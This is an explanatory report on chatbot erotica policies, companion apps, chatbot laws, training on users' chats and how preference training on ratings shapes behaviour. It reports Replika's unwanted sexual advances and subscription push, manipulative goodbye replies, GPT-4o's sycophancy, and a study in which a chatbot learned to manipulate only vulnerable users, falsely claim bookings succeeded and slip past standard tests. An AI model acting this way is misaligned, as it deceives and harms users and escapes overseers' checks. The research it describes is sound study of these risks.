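### Permitting it behind an age check

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an adult mode for ChatGPT that would allow adults the explicit chats it refused to minors. He said the company wanted to "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI planned to launch the mode that December, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026. In March it shelved the plan indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI said it would first research the long-term effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment.

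OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers struggled to make them produce it reliably. When the engineers trained the models on data that included sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out.

Age estimation was the other obstacle. OpenAI relied on software that infers a user's age, and The Next Web reports an error rate of about 10 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports more specifically that the system mistook minors for adults in about 12 per cent of cases. With 100 million users under 18 a week, it would classify about 12 million minors as adults. Most of them might never ask for erotica, but the check would not stop those who did.

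OpenAI could make the system stricter, but it would then misclassify more adults as minors. Suppose ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, 700 million of them adults, and a stricter setting lets through 2 per cent of minors but misclassifies 15 per cent of adults. Two million minors would still get adult access, while 105 million adults would have to prove their age or accept the teenage version. Proof usually requires an identity document or a face scan, which many people won't want to link to an account they use for erotica.

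OpenAI's advisory board on well-being unanimously opposed the plan, and one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach". Some investors saw little to gain from the feature and a lot of reputational risk. TechSpot connects their worries to the Grok image episode, which had led some places to ban Grok, and notes that OpenAI was turning towards business products. This fits the calculation above, in which a large company loses more from even a small drop in business customers than it gains from new subscriptions.

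Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that the planned adult mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic requests.

### Promoting it

xAI took the opposite course in July 2025, when it added animated companions to its Grok app. The best known, Ani, is an anime-style woman who flirts with the user. Conversation raises a relationship score, and a higher score unlocks more sexual behaviour. At launch the companions were a feature for paying subscribers, which tied the sexual content directly to income.

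A score like this makes the logs harder to interpret. Some people will flirt with Ani because they came to flirt and others because they want to reach the next level, but both would look like sexual demand in the logs. To separate the two, xAI could remove the score for a random group of users and compare how often each group sent sexual messages.

Replika offers better evidence that design can create sexual conversations users didn't ask for. In the Drexel University study mentioned earlier, Namvarpour and colleagues collected 154,315 Replika reviews from Google's store, written between 2017 and 2023. They removed very short and long reviews and kept 35,105 negative ones. They used GPT-3.5 to pick out 1,040 that seemed to complain of sexual harassment by the chatbot, then read those and kept 800, or 2.3 per cent of the negative reviews.

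In 177 of the 800 reviews, users complained that the chatbot continued its sexual advances after they objected. Another 106 described unwanted photographs or requests for them, and 85 described safety features that failed. The advances continued after users downvoted sexual replies, typed "stop" or set the relationship to "brother". Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors.

The complaints most relevant to the business model come from 93 reviews that describe what the researchers call a seductive marketing scheme. The chatbot started a romantic or sexual conversation, or sent a blurred picture, and the app then prompted the user to subscribe to continue. One user received such an offer at the seventh message. In each case, a log would show a sexual conversation even though the product had started it.

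The timing also suggests that design contributed to the complaints. Complaints rose after Replika introduced selfies around September 2022, when erotic selfies were available only for female characters. They peaked at 2.97 per cent of monthly reviews when erotic selfies of male characters followed in December 2022, and fell after the February 2023 restrictions. (The paper's text puts the peak in December 2023, but its data end two months before that.) Media coverage probably didn't cause the peak, since most of it came afterwards. The fall is harder to attribute to the restrictions, because users who disliked the advances may already have left.

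These complaints don't measure how common the advances were, but they mean that a rise in sexual messages after a product change doesn't prove that users wanted more of them.

Companion apps can also prolong conversations that users are trying to end. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes a working paper by Julian De Freitas and colleagues on how these apps respond to goodbyes. Many replied with emotionally manipulative messages. Users then stayed longer and wrote more, in some cases up to 14 times as much as they otherwise would have after saying goodbye, though they might otherwise have written only a message or two. A company that judges its product by session length would count those extra messages as success.

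### Keeping minors out

Character.AI announced in late October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. It first limited these chats to two hours a day, then ended them by 25 November and offered minors guided interactive stories instead. Adults could still role-play, so the company gave up only part of its audience. The rule depends on identifying minors, a problem OpenAI also faced with its adult mode.

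Excluding minors also doesn't restrict what adults can create for one another. Kieserman and colleagues found that Character.AI checked the descriptions of new chatbots against a list of banned words, but the check worked inconsistently. They reported one chatbot described as a paedophile, and it was still online several months later.

OpenAI chose a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers rather than a ban. Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*, reported on 18 August that the company would try to enrol all young users automatically. Seven weeks later, Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews media for families, published its tests of the new version. The promised guardrails didn't work as described, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*. Testers deliberately look for failures,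 so their results show that the guardrails can fail but not how often teenagers encounter those failures.

### Does refusal push people somewhere worse?

People who favour allowing erotica argue that adults may lawfully read and write it, and that a company should not supervise their private fiction. The AI Dungeon players had a strong case on this point, because enforcing a rule against illegal stories meant strangers would read legal ones. Age checks raise a similar objection, since every adult has to give up some privacy to keep minors out.

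Those who favour refusal worry less about the text than about its readers, particularly minors who pass as adults and users who become dependent. OpenAI's advisers feared that explicit chats would encourage unhealthy attachments, and the grief of some Replika users shows how strong such attachments can become. Their grief doesn't show that the relationships had harmed them. Butterworth's wife had accepted his relationship with his chatbot, and another user had turned to his, with his wife's approval, while she had health problems.

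Another argument for allowing these interactions is that refusals drive people to unmoderated models, where nobody checks for illegal content or responds to a suicidal message. The OpenRouter traffic and the exposed private servers described earlier show that people use open models for role-play, but not that they switched to them because of refusals.

Whether displacement makes refusal counterproductive depends on two numbers. Let m be the share of refused users who move to a laxer service, and R the number of times riskier that service is. If those who don't move face no risk from this content, refusal increases total harm only when:

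m × R > 1

If the laxer service is twice as risky, refusal increases total harm only if more than half of the refused users move to it. If it is ten times as risky, more than one in ten is enough. For chatbots, nobody has measured the relative risk or the share of users who move. The formula also leaves out the enjoyment lost by adults who would not have been harmed, which supporters of adult freedom would weigh heavily.

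The answer could differ by type of content. Erotica about invented adults poses little risk to most users, and they can easily switch services, so the case for allowing it is fairly strong if the age check works. Sexual images of real people might harm the victim just as much when they are made on a laxer service. R would then be close to 1, and refusal would reduce harm if even a few users gave up.

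### What the law requires

Most of the new rules on companion chatbots concern disclosure, self-harm and minors rather than erotica for adults. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companion services to have a procedure for responding to suicidal messages and to remind users at least every three hours of continued use that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a suicide procedure. For users the company knows are minors, it adds break reminders and measures against sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

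The word "knows" gives companies a reason not to check users' ages closely. A company that estimates ages will know about more minors, and so owe these protections to more of them, than one that accepts the birthdays users enter.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that manipulate people, or exploit vulnerabilities such as youth, in ways that cause significant harm. The ban might cover a companion chatbot that pressures a lonely teenager not to log off, but a regulator would have to prove the harm. Data protection law has had a more concrete effect. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million, partly because the app had no adequate age check.

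Britain's Online Safety Act has required effective age checks for online pornography since July 2025. As passed in 2023, the Act exempts text-only pornography, so its rules are stricter for an image generator than for a chatbot that writes the same scene.

US states have also sued chatbot companies under older consumer protection laws. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* predicted that such cases would increase sharply in 2026, and described a federal inquiry into chatbots' effects on children and a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors. On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. According to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, the subpoena demands records on sycophancy and on how the company keeps users engaged and treats minors.

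Eight states went further on 14 October and sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separate suits that share lawyers and much of their text, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Florida had brought a similar suit in June. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it was not. They also allege that the company collected children's data without proper consent and that it tried to build dependency, citing sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence.

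Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Arizona alleges ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to share personal information and at times discouraged them from telling their parents. No court has ruled on these claims. Because the main charge is deception, OpenAI could reduce its future legal risk either by making the product safer or by promising less, but only making it safer would help users.

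OpenAI replied that it has built protections for teenagers and wants rules for the whole industry. It added that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that they average under 15 minutes a day. That average is compatible with a serious problem among heavy users. If 2 per cent of teenagers spent five hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent nine minutes, the average would still be under 15 minutes.

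The potential costs are large. Levy reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $18 billion to end a trial over teenage social media addiction and settle claims from nearly every state. That is about a thousand times the yearly income Replika could have earned from subscriptions when it withdrew erotic role-play.

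## Which of these conversations become training data?

Most large chatbot companies may train new models on consumers' conversations unless the user opts out, so a request for erotica or for help with revenge can end up in the next model's training data. How often that happens is unknown, because the companies don't publish how much flagged text they remove before training.

In 2025, researchers at Stanford University reviewed the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six trained on chats by default and some kept chats indefinitely, according to Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*. Most let users opt out, but some did not.

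### What the companies' terms allow

Anthropic had changed its policy only that August. Until then, it had generally not trained Claude on consumers' chats unless they sent feedback or the company had flagged the chat for a safety review. It then asked everyone on its consumer plans to choose whether to allow training, with the switch already set to on. If people left it on, Anthropic could keep their chats for five years instead of 30 days. According to Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training*, the company removes the link between a chat and the user's ID, such as an email address, before using it, but that step alone doesn't hide the identity of a user who typed her own name or her husband's.

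OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations by default, and users can opt out in the settings or through a privacy portal. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, opting out covers only new conversations. Temporary chats stay out of training unless the user saves them, and business customers' chats stay out unless the customer agrees to share them.

If a user who has opted out of training gives a reply a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. A woman who spends two hours describing her marriage and then approves the last answer has permitted the company to use all of it, perhaps without realising.

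Deleting a chat doesn't always remove it either. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company keeps saved chats until the user deletes them, then erases them within 30 days. But it may keep a deleted chat for security or legal reasons, or if it has already removed identifying details and separated the chat from the account. A copy prepared for training could fall under that last exception.

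Google, Meta and xAI also trained on consumer chats by default in 2025. Google kept adults' Gemini chats for 18 months unless they changed the setting, which was off for users under 18 unless they turned it on. If human reviewers had read a chat, Google kept it for up to three years, even if the user deleted it. xAI let Grok users opt out of training, while Meta gave users in the United States no general way to opt out for chats with its assistant.

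The companion app Character.AI also trains on its users' interactions. People in Britain and the European Economic Area can opt out, but only for what they write afterwards, according to BAA Atlas' *Does Character.AI train on your data?*, which cites the company's policy.

The terms are least informative about minors' chats and flagged chats, which matter most here. OpenAI excludes people who say they are under 18 from its published usage figures, but its help pages on training describe no similar exclusion for minors' chats or flagged ones. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes filters that remove hate speech and adult content from web pages before training, but no equivalent filter for users' chats. OpenAI may well have one, but its filtering of web pages does not show that it does.

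### Four uses of one conversation

Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a frightening message to send to his former wife. The chatbot writes one, he clicks thumbs up, and the next day he returns for another. A developer could use this conversation in four ways:

| Use | What the developer takes | What the program learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | The request and the reply | To write similar replies |
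| Reward model, from ratings | The reply and the thumbs up | To give similar replies high scores |
| Reward model, from implicit feedback | The reply and the man's return | To give high scores to replies that bring people back |
| Safety classifier | The request, labelled as a threat | To recognise similar requests |

In the first three rows, training on the conversation makes the next model more likely to help with threats, while in the last row it helps a classifier stop them. A developer can also teach the model to refuse by replacing the reply with a refusal before fine-tuning.

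Companies have a safety reason to keep some harmful conversations, because a classifier needs examples of what people really type. In ToxicChat, Lin and colleagues found that tools trained on social media missed most toxic requests to a chatbot. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Vicuna model on messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, using about 1,000 of the most strongly flagged messages in each category along with ordinary messages. The model's score on the hand-labelled test mentioned earlier rose from 0.35 to 0.65, compared with 0.71 for the far larger GPT-4. The test messages came from the same log as the training messages, so the gain might be smaller on another service.

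Anthropic's 2025 terms allowed it to use flagged chats to train the models that enforce its rules, even if the user had opted out of ordinary training. It could keep those chats for up to two years.

Keeping such conversations is risky because records of people's worst moments are an attractive target for thieves and blackmailers. The Chat & Ask AI leak, which exposed questions about suicide, shows that this danger is realistic. A company could limit the risk by storing flagged chats separately, letting few people read them and using them only for classifiers. Deleting everything would protect privacy better, but the company would lose those examples for its classifier.

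### What open developers did with the public logs

Developers who release their models openly often describe their training data in more detail than the large companies do. Vicuna, released in March 2023, was an early example. Its developers fine-tuned a model from Meta on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. They reported removing some inappropriate or low-quality conversations but did not say how many.

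Vicuna's developers then put it on the free chat page that supplied much of the next log, LMSYS-Chat-1M, and other developers later trained models on that log. A ChatGPT conversation that someone posted in early 2023 could therefore influence Vicuna's replies, and those replies could become training data for other models.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, WildLlama, on the raw WildChat conversations. They reported that it beat other open models of its size on a standard test of conversation, but not GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The test measures how well a model answers, so the result doesn't show whether the sexual and abusive text in WildChat made WildLlama less safe.

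Zheng and colleagues compared two ways of choosing conversations from their log. One set contained about 45,000 conversations with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the other about 39,000 conversations with open models that users had voted for. The model trained on the second set did worse, but the comparison is little help in judging whether votes are a good guide, because the open models of 2023 also gave weaker answers.

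Later developers have been more selective. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues (2024) at the Allen Institute for AI assembled about 939,000 training examples. They took 100,000 of these from WildChat, using only conversations that GPT-4 had answered. This filters for the quality of the replies but doesn't by itself remove explicit requests, since GPT-4 users made those too.

NVIDIA gave an unusually clear account of its filtering for Nemotron-4 340B, a model it released in 2024. It took users' prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and generated new replies so that its model wouldn't copy the old chatbots' answers. NVIDIA removed prompts flagged as potentially unsafe from the fine-tuning data because it didn't want to elicit undesirable dialogue, but it kept them for preference training so that the model could learn to tell safe replies from unsafe ones.

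### What the large companies don't disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Character.AI do not publish comparable details for their commercial models. None discloses how many flagged conversations it removes before training, how many harmful ones its filter misses, or how much weight it gives to users' ratings. OpenAI confirms that it may use conversations with ratings, but does not say whether it also treats a user's return or a long session as approval.

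A rough calculation shows why the missing numbers matter. Take the service imagined earlier, with a billion conversations a week, including 100,000 in which users ask for help with violence. If the company trained on one conversation in every 1,000, chosen at random, 100 of those requests would reach the training set each week without a filter. A filter that caught 90 per cent would let through 10, and one with the 11.7 per cent recall that OpenAI's 2023 classifier achieved on ToxicChat would let through 88. Either number may be too small to matter in a sample of a million conversations, but both depend on random sampling. If the company prefers conversations that users rated highly or continued for a long time, it could end up with many more or many fewer.

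How much weight a developer gives ratings is just as important. It could use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to determine what counts as a good answer, or only to choose between answers that have already passed a safety check. Either use would fit a policy that the company "may" use feedback for training.

### The sale of Character.AI's chats

A different company may also come to own users' conversations. Character.AI's developer filed for bankruptcy in the federal court in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and asked to sell substantially all its assets, according to the court's notice reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia oppose the sale of users' data, as Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

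These logs are unusually intimate. The US Justice Department's bankruptcy office told the court that Character.AI has 12 million monthly users, who typically spend two hours a day on it (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). When users asked whether their conversations were private, the chatbot told them it would share nothing without their permission. The department called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" and said it seems to let the company sell at least some chat histories.

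The first bidder for the app was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed one day before Character.AI identified it. The judge made Character.AI reveal that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind the company, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contract that the two companies signed on 16 November. The contract requires a court order that lets the chats move without asking users again and frees the buyer from liability for past conversations. Character.AI's promises in the contract about users' consent and age checks expire when the sale closes, and the buyer accepts no privacy or safety rules after that. The contract would not stop the new owner from training further models on the chats, although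 privacy law and any policy the owner offers users would still apply.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a higher bid of over $32 million, so the final terms may differ. Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) denies that this is "a sale of user data to a data buyer". The company says the chats are moving so people can keep using their accounts and characters. That is plausible, since a companion that had lost its whole history would be of little use to most people. But this reason doesn't limit what else the buyer may do with the chats.

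Character.AI also promises not to transfer the accounts or associated data of users under 18. According to the states, minors hold 2.1 million of its more than 21 million U.S. accounts. The promise can protect only minors the company has identified, and it is unclear whether it covers what a user wrote at 16 once she has turned 18.

Even if all minors' chats were excluded, the sale would still include the models that Character.AI has already trained. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, points out that deleting a conversation doesn't erase what a model learned from it, and that outsiders can sometimes recover personal details from a trained model. OpenAI argues that its models don't store copies of their training text. These positions are closer than they sound, because a model contains adjusted numbers instead of files but can still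 reproduce some passages, especially those that appeared many times in its training text. OpenAI removes duplicates partly to reduce that risk.

On 20 November the states asked the judge to exclude the most sensitive data and any models trained on it. They cited orders by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which in 2022 made the weight-loss company WW destroy models built on data from children under 13. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that Character.AI used young children's disclosures without their parents' consent, but no court has ruled on that. Selling the models would let the company profit from data it may have had no right to use, but destroying them could ruin the app for its adult users and leave less money for the company's creditors.

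Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how Character.AI built its models. The court may be able to find out, because Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it has records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. The US Trustee, part of the Justice Department, appointed a privacy ombudsman in November, and the judge is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

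## What does preference training learn from users who want harmful answers?

Preference training rewards whatever raters approve of, so a small group of users can make a chatbot more willing to give harmful answers. This can happen if they rate far more answers than other people do, if hardly anyone else rates answers to that kind of request, or if the chatbot can distinguish them from other users. In experiments with simulated users, chatbots have learned to manipulate only the users who reward manipulation. The evidence from real products is weaker, because companies combine ratings with other rewards and publish little about how they do so.

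### From votes to a reward

Suppose a user asks for a cruel message to a former partner. Answer A writes it, while answer B declines and offers a calmer draft. Raters choose between them, and the reward model has to give each answer a score, or reward, that predicts the votes. Conventional reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

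P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning a vote. If answer A's reward is higher by 1, it should win 73 per cent of votes, and if it is higher by 2, it should win 88 per cent.

To find the rewards, training penalises the reward model for each vote by minus the logarithm of the chance it gave to that result. If a share p of voters chose A, the average penalty is smallest when the predicted chance equals p. The gap between the rewards is then:

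r_A − r_B = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

This method is still in use. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta applied it to the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

Now suppose that 3 per cent of users choose the cruel message 90 per cent of the time. The other 97 per cent choose it 40 per cent of the time, perhaps because they find refusals annoying. If everyone votes equally often, the cruel message gets 0.03 × 90 + 0.97 × 40 = 41.5 per cent of the votes. Its reward is 0.34 lower than the calmer answer's, so training discourages it.

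If the 3 per cent vote ten times as often as everyone else, the cruel message wins 51.8 per cent of the votes and gets the higher reward, even though nobody has changed their mind. The two messages tie when the 3 per cent vote about eight times as often. Real logs are far more lopsided. In WildChat, the heaviest fiction users had nearly 200 times as many fiction conversations as the others.

Users of a real product also rate only the answers to their own requests. If all of the 3 per cent ask for cruel messages but only one in fifty of the other users does, the cruel message gets 70 per cent of the votes, even if each person who asks votes only once.

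A reward model also scores an answer in light of the conversation before it. If that conversation shows that the user is one of the 3 per cent, the model can learn a separate gap for such users, which the majority's votes don't affect.

| Who votes on the cruel message | Share in favour | Reward gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone, equally often | 41.5% | −0.34 |
| Everyone, but the 3 per cent vote ten times as often | 51.8% | +0.07 |
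| All of the 3 per cent and one in fifty of the rest | 70.4% | +0.86 |
| Only the 3 per cent, because the model recognises them | 90% | +2.2 |

Small gaps matter because the next stage of training can amplify them. Developers usually add a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the chatbot's earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of answer A over answer B by exp((r_A − r_B) ÷ β). If a chatbot used to write the cruel message half the time and β is 0.1, then after training on equal votes it would write the message 3 per cent of the time. If the 3 per cent of users voted ten times as often, the votes would shift by ten percentage points and the chatbot would write the message 67 per cent of the time.

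### Chatbots that manipulated only some users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a chatbot can recognise the users who reward harmful answers. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. They trained the chatbot on individual ratings, like a thumbs up or down, rather than comparisons between answers. After each round, they collected new conversations with the updated chatbot and trained it again.

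In one setting, users talked to the chatbot as they would to a therapist, for example about a temptation to take drugs. Only 2 per cent of them rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour, and the rest rewarded sound advice. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2 per cent and kept giving the others sound advice. The users' background descriptions suggested who was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but it still learned to target the 2 per cent when the descriptions omitted these traits.

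Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the change. The chatbot scored about the same as the original when such users made up 2 per cent of those it was trained with. This is to be expected if the harmful behaviour appears only with certain users and the tests don't imitate them.

In another setting, users asked the chatbot to book trips, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but began to talk users out of travelling instead. Adding general safety data also helped little, even when it made up three quarters of the training data.

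These experiments used simulated users, whose ratings the researchers designed to favour harmful answers. The results show what training on such ratings can do to a model, but not how many real users would give them. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to today's leading systems. A more capable model might be less likely to learn the harmful behaviour because of its safety training, or it might be better at identifying users it can safely manipulate.

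### What real users reward

Some users praise chatbots for answering harmful requests. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used a language model to find messages in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M that praised or criticised the chatbot's previous answer. From each log they took 1,000 requests that led to praise, 1,000 that led to criticism and 1,000 at random, and scored them for toxicity. In both logs, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising the chatbot for not refusing an inappropriate request.

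The difference was small and based on unreliable labels. In conversations the researchers labelled by hand, the language model chose correctly between praise, criticism and neither only 55 per cent of the time. Refusals made up less than 3 per cent of answers, so most criticism must have had some other cause.

When refusals are rare, a few reactions to them can determine what a reward model learns about refusing. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on about 186,000 reactions from WildChat. Such reactions are hard to collect. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82 per cent expressed no view of the previous answer, 17 per cent were negative and 1 per cent were positive.

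Some of the negative reactions came from users whose requests the chatbot had been right to refuse. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find and correct about 572 labels from these reactions, or 0.3 per cent of the data. They then tested the reward model on pairs of answers to sensitive requests in which the refusal was the better answer. A version with 4 billion parameters scored the refusal higher in 90.4 per cent of pairs with the corrections, compared with 28.5 per cent without them, which is well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

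The corrections also made the reward model less accurate on harmless requests. It scored the helpful answer above the refusal in 97 per cent of pairs without the corrections, but in only 72 per cent with them. A chatbot trained on the corrected version might therefore refuse too many harmless requests. Even so, the result shows how a few hundred annoyed users could undo a safety rule without intending to.

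Users also approve of some answers that may mislead them. Sharma and colleagues examined a sample of more than half a million rated Claude conversations. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received a thumbs up more often than average, and the pattern was consistent across subject areas.

Approval was also above average when users seemed to have actually adopted a false belief. It was well below average when there were signs that users had made judgments or taken actions that went against their own values, probably because those signs often included regret. Ratings can therefore help a company identify a message that the user wishes they hadn't sent, but a company that relies on them is likely to treat a convincing falsehood as a success.

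This evidence doesn't establish that users liked the distortion itself. Users rated whole conversations, and none of them also rated a more cautious version of the same conversation. Someone might approve of a well-written message without caring that the chatbot had made all the decisions in it.

### Does approval reach the reward model?

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that invited answers likely to take over the user's judgement, such as flat moral verdicts. The researchers kept the 360 that most reliably produced such answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and the preference model picked the best from larger and larger sets of them.

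Picking the best of many answers reveals even a weak preference. Suppose 5 per cent of answers take over the user's judgement, and the preference model picks such an answer whenever one is available. It would pick one 19 per cent of the time from four answers and 81 per cent of the time from 32.

In the actual test, a wider choice barely changed the share of such answers. Reassuringly, the preference model did not show the strong preference for them that users' ratings would suggest, but it also did little to discourage them. This average could hide opposite preferences on different subjects, and the model that classified the answers sometimes labeled seemingly equivalent answers differently.

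### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a real product is an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. On 27 April the company changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

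The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The other changes involved memory and newer data, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it did not publish a version of the model trained without the ratings. The episode is therefore good evidence that a combination of changes that includes user ratings can make a model more sycophantic, but it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

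The episode is stronger evidence about testing. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. A trial that measures approval can't catch a fault that users approve of, and if flattery gets higher ratings in the training data, it will probably get them in the trial too.

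### Training on engagement

Companies can also treat users' behaviour as a sign of approval. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model for the companion app Chai to predict whether a user would send another message after a reply, or press the button for a new version of it. The chatbot then wrote four possible replies each time, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

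In tests on real users, this made conversations up to 70 per cent longer. One 30-day test compared different signals with having no reward model at all:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a new version | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

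Predicting continuation lengthened conversations the most but was the worst of the three at bringing users back. Session length is therefore a poor measure of whether people want to return, let alone whether the conversation was good for them. Irvine and colleagues' main results measure engagement, not harm.

The continuation signal would also reward the manipulative replies to goodbyes that some companion apps send, as long as the user answers them.

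Chai's training data also gave heavy users extra influence. It contained one example per chatbot reply, so a session with 200 replies supplied about as many examples as 67 three-reply sessions. If a few people have very long violent or sexual role-plays, the reward model will learn a great deal from them about which replies keep a conversation going.

Meta gave users' behaviour a smaller role. Nie and colleagues relied mainly on trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. They found users' signals too noisy to be the main reward and used only two, a thumbs up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, to help select training examples. They also filtered conversations for safety and capped each character's share at 3 per cent.

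The goal was still engagement, and the best result across eight public releases was a 19.4 per cent increase in use among people who used the characters at all. Nie and colleagues list needless refusals and preachy tone among their main measures of the replies, but not flattery or users' dependence. A company that tracks only complaints about excessive caution may push its chatbot too far towards compliance.

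Training harder on the same reward also has limits. The reward model for user conversations scored one release's replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7 per cent of comparisons, yet use among active users fell by 2.9 per cent. Nie and colleagues concluded that the chatbot had learned to exploit the reward model's errors, and from then on they treated a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning.

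Other recent work learns from each user separately. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), for example, describes a system that adjusts which of a user's stored preferences a chatbot recalls. If the user carries on without correcting the chatbot or repeating a preference, the system treats the last reply as a success. The method isn't meant for harmful requests, but it would treat them the same way. A man who accepts one threatening message and asks for another would teach the system that he likes threats, and other users' preferences would not offset his.

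*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) trains shopping assistants on real sessions that ended in a purchase. A purchase is better evidence than a thumbs up that the customer wanted the product, but it doesn't show whether the customer later regretted buying it.

### Poisoning through ratings

Some users may rate answers dishonestly to change the model, which researchers call data poisoning. Williams and colleagues list this as a risk but did not test it. They also point out that users could, deliberately or not, train a chatbot to behave harmfully only towards people who share their profile.

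The number of false votes needed to change a result depends on the number of honest ones. In the first row of the table above, 41.5 per cent of voters favour the cruel message. With a million honest votes, that message would need 170,000 extra votes to tie, but with 200 it would need only 34. Ratings on common subjects such as homework are therefore hard to manipulate, while ratings on rare and dangerous requests could be fairly easy to manipulate unless the company screens them.

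Users can have a similar effect without intending to change the next model. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Liu and colleagues found people who praised a chatbot to encourage it to go further with a harmful task. If a company trains on that praise as honest feedback, it will reward the answers its safety rules were supposed to prevent.

### Can other rewards outweigh the ratings?

Ratings are now only one of several influences on training. Sharma and colleagues note that training has moved well beyond human feedback and often includes examples generated from written principles. OpenAI also rewards answers for being correct, safe and consistent with its published rules. A strong enough penalty for harmful answers can cancel out any approval they receive.

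Whether user ratings lead a model to flatter depends on their weight in the total reward. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, while ratings from users who love flattery score it 2.2 points above. The honest answer scores 0.68 points higher overall if ratings make up 10 per cent of the total reward, but 0.28 points lower if they make up 40 per cent. The two answers score equally at about 31 per cent. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is consistent with a change of this kind, although the company did not publish its weights.

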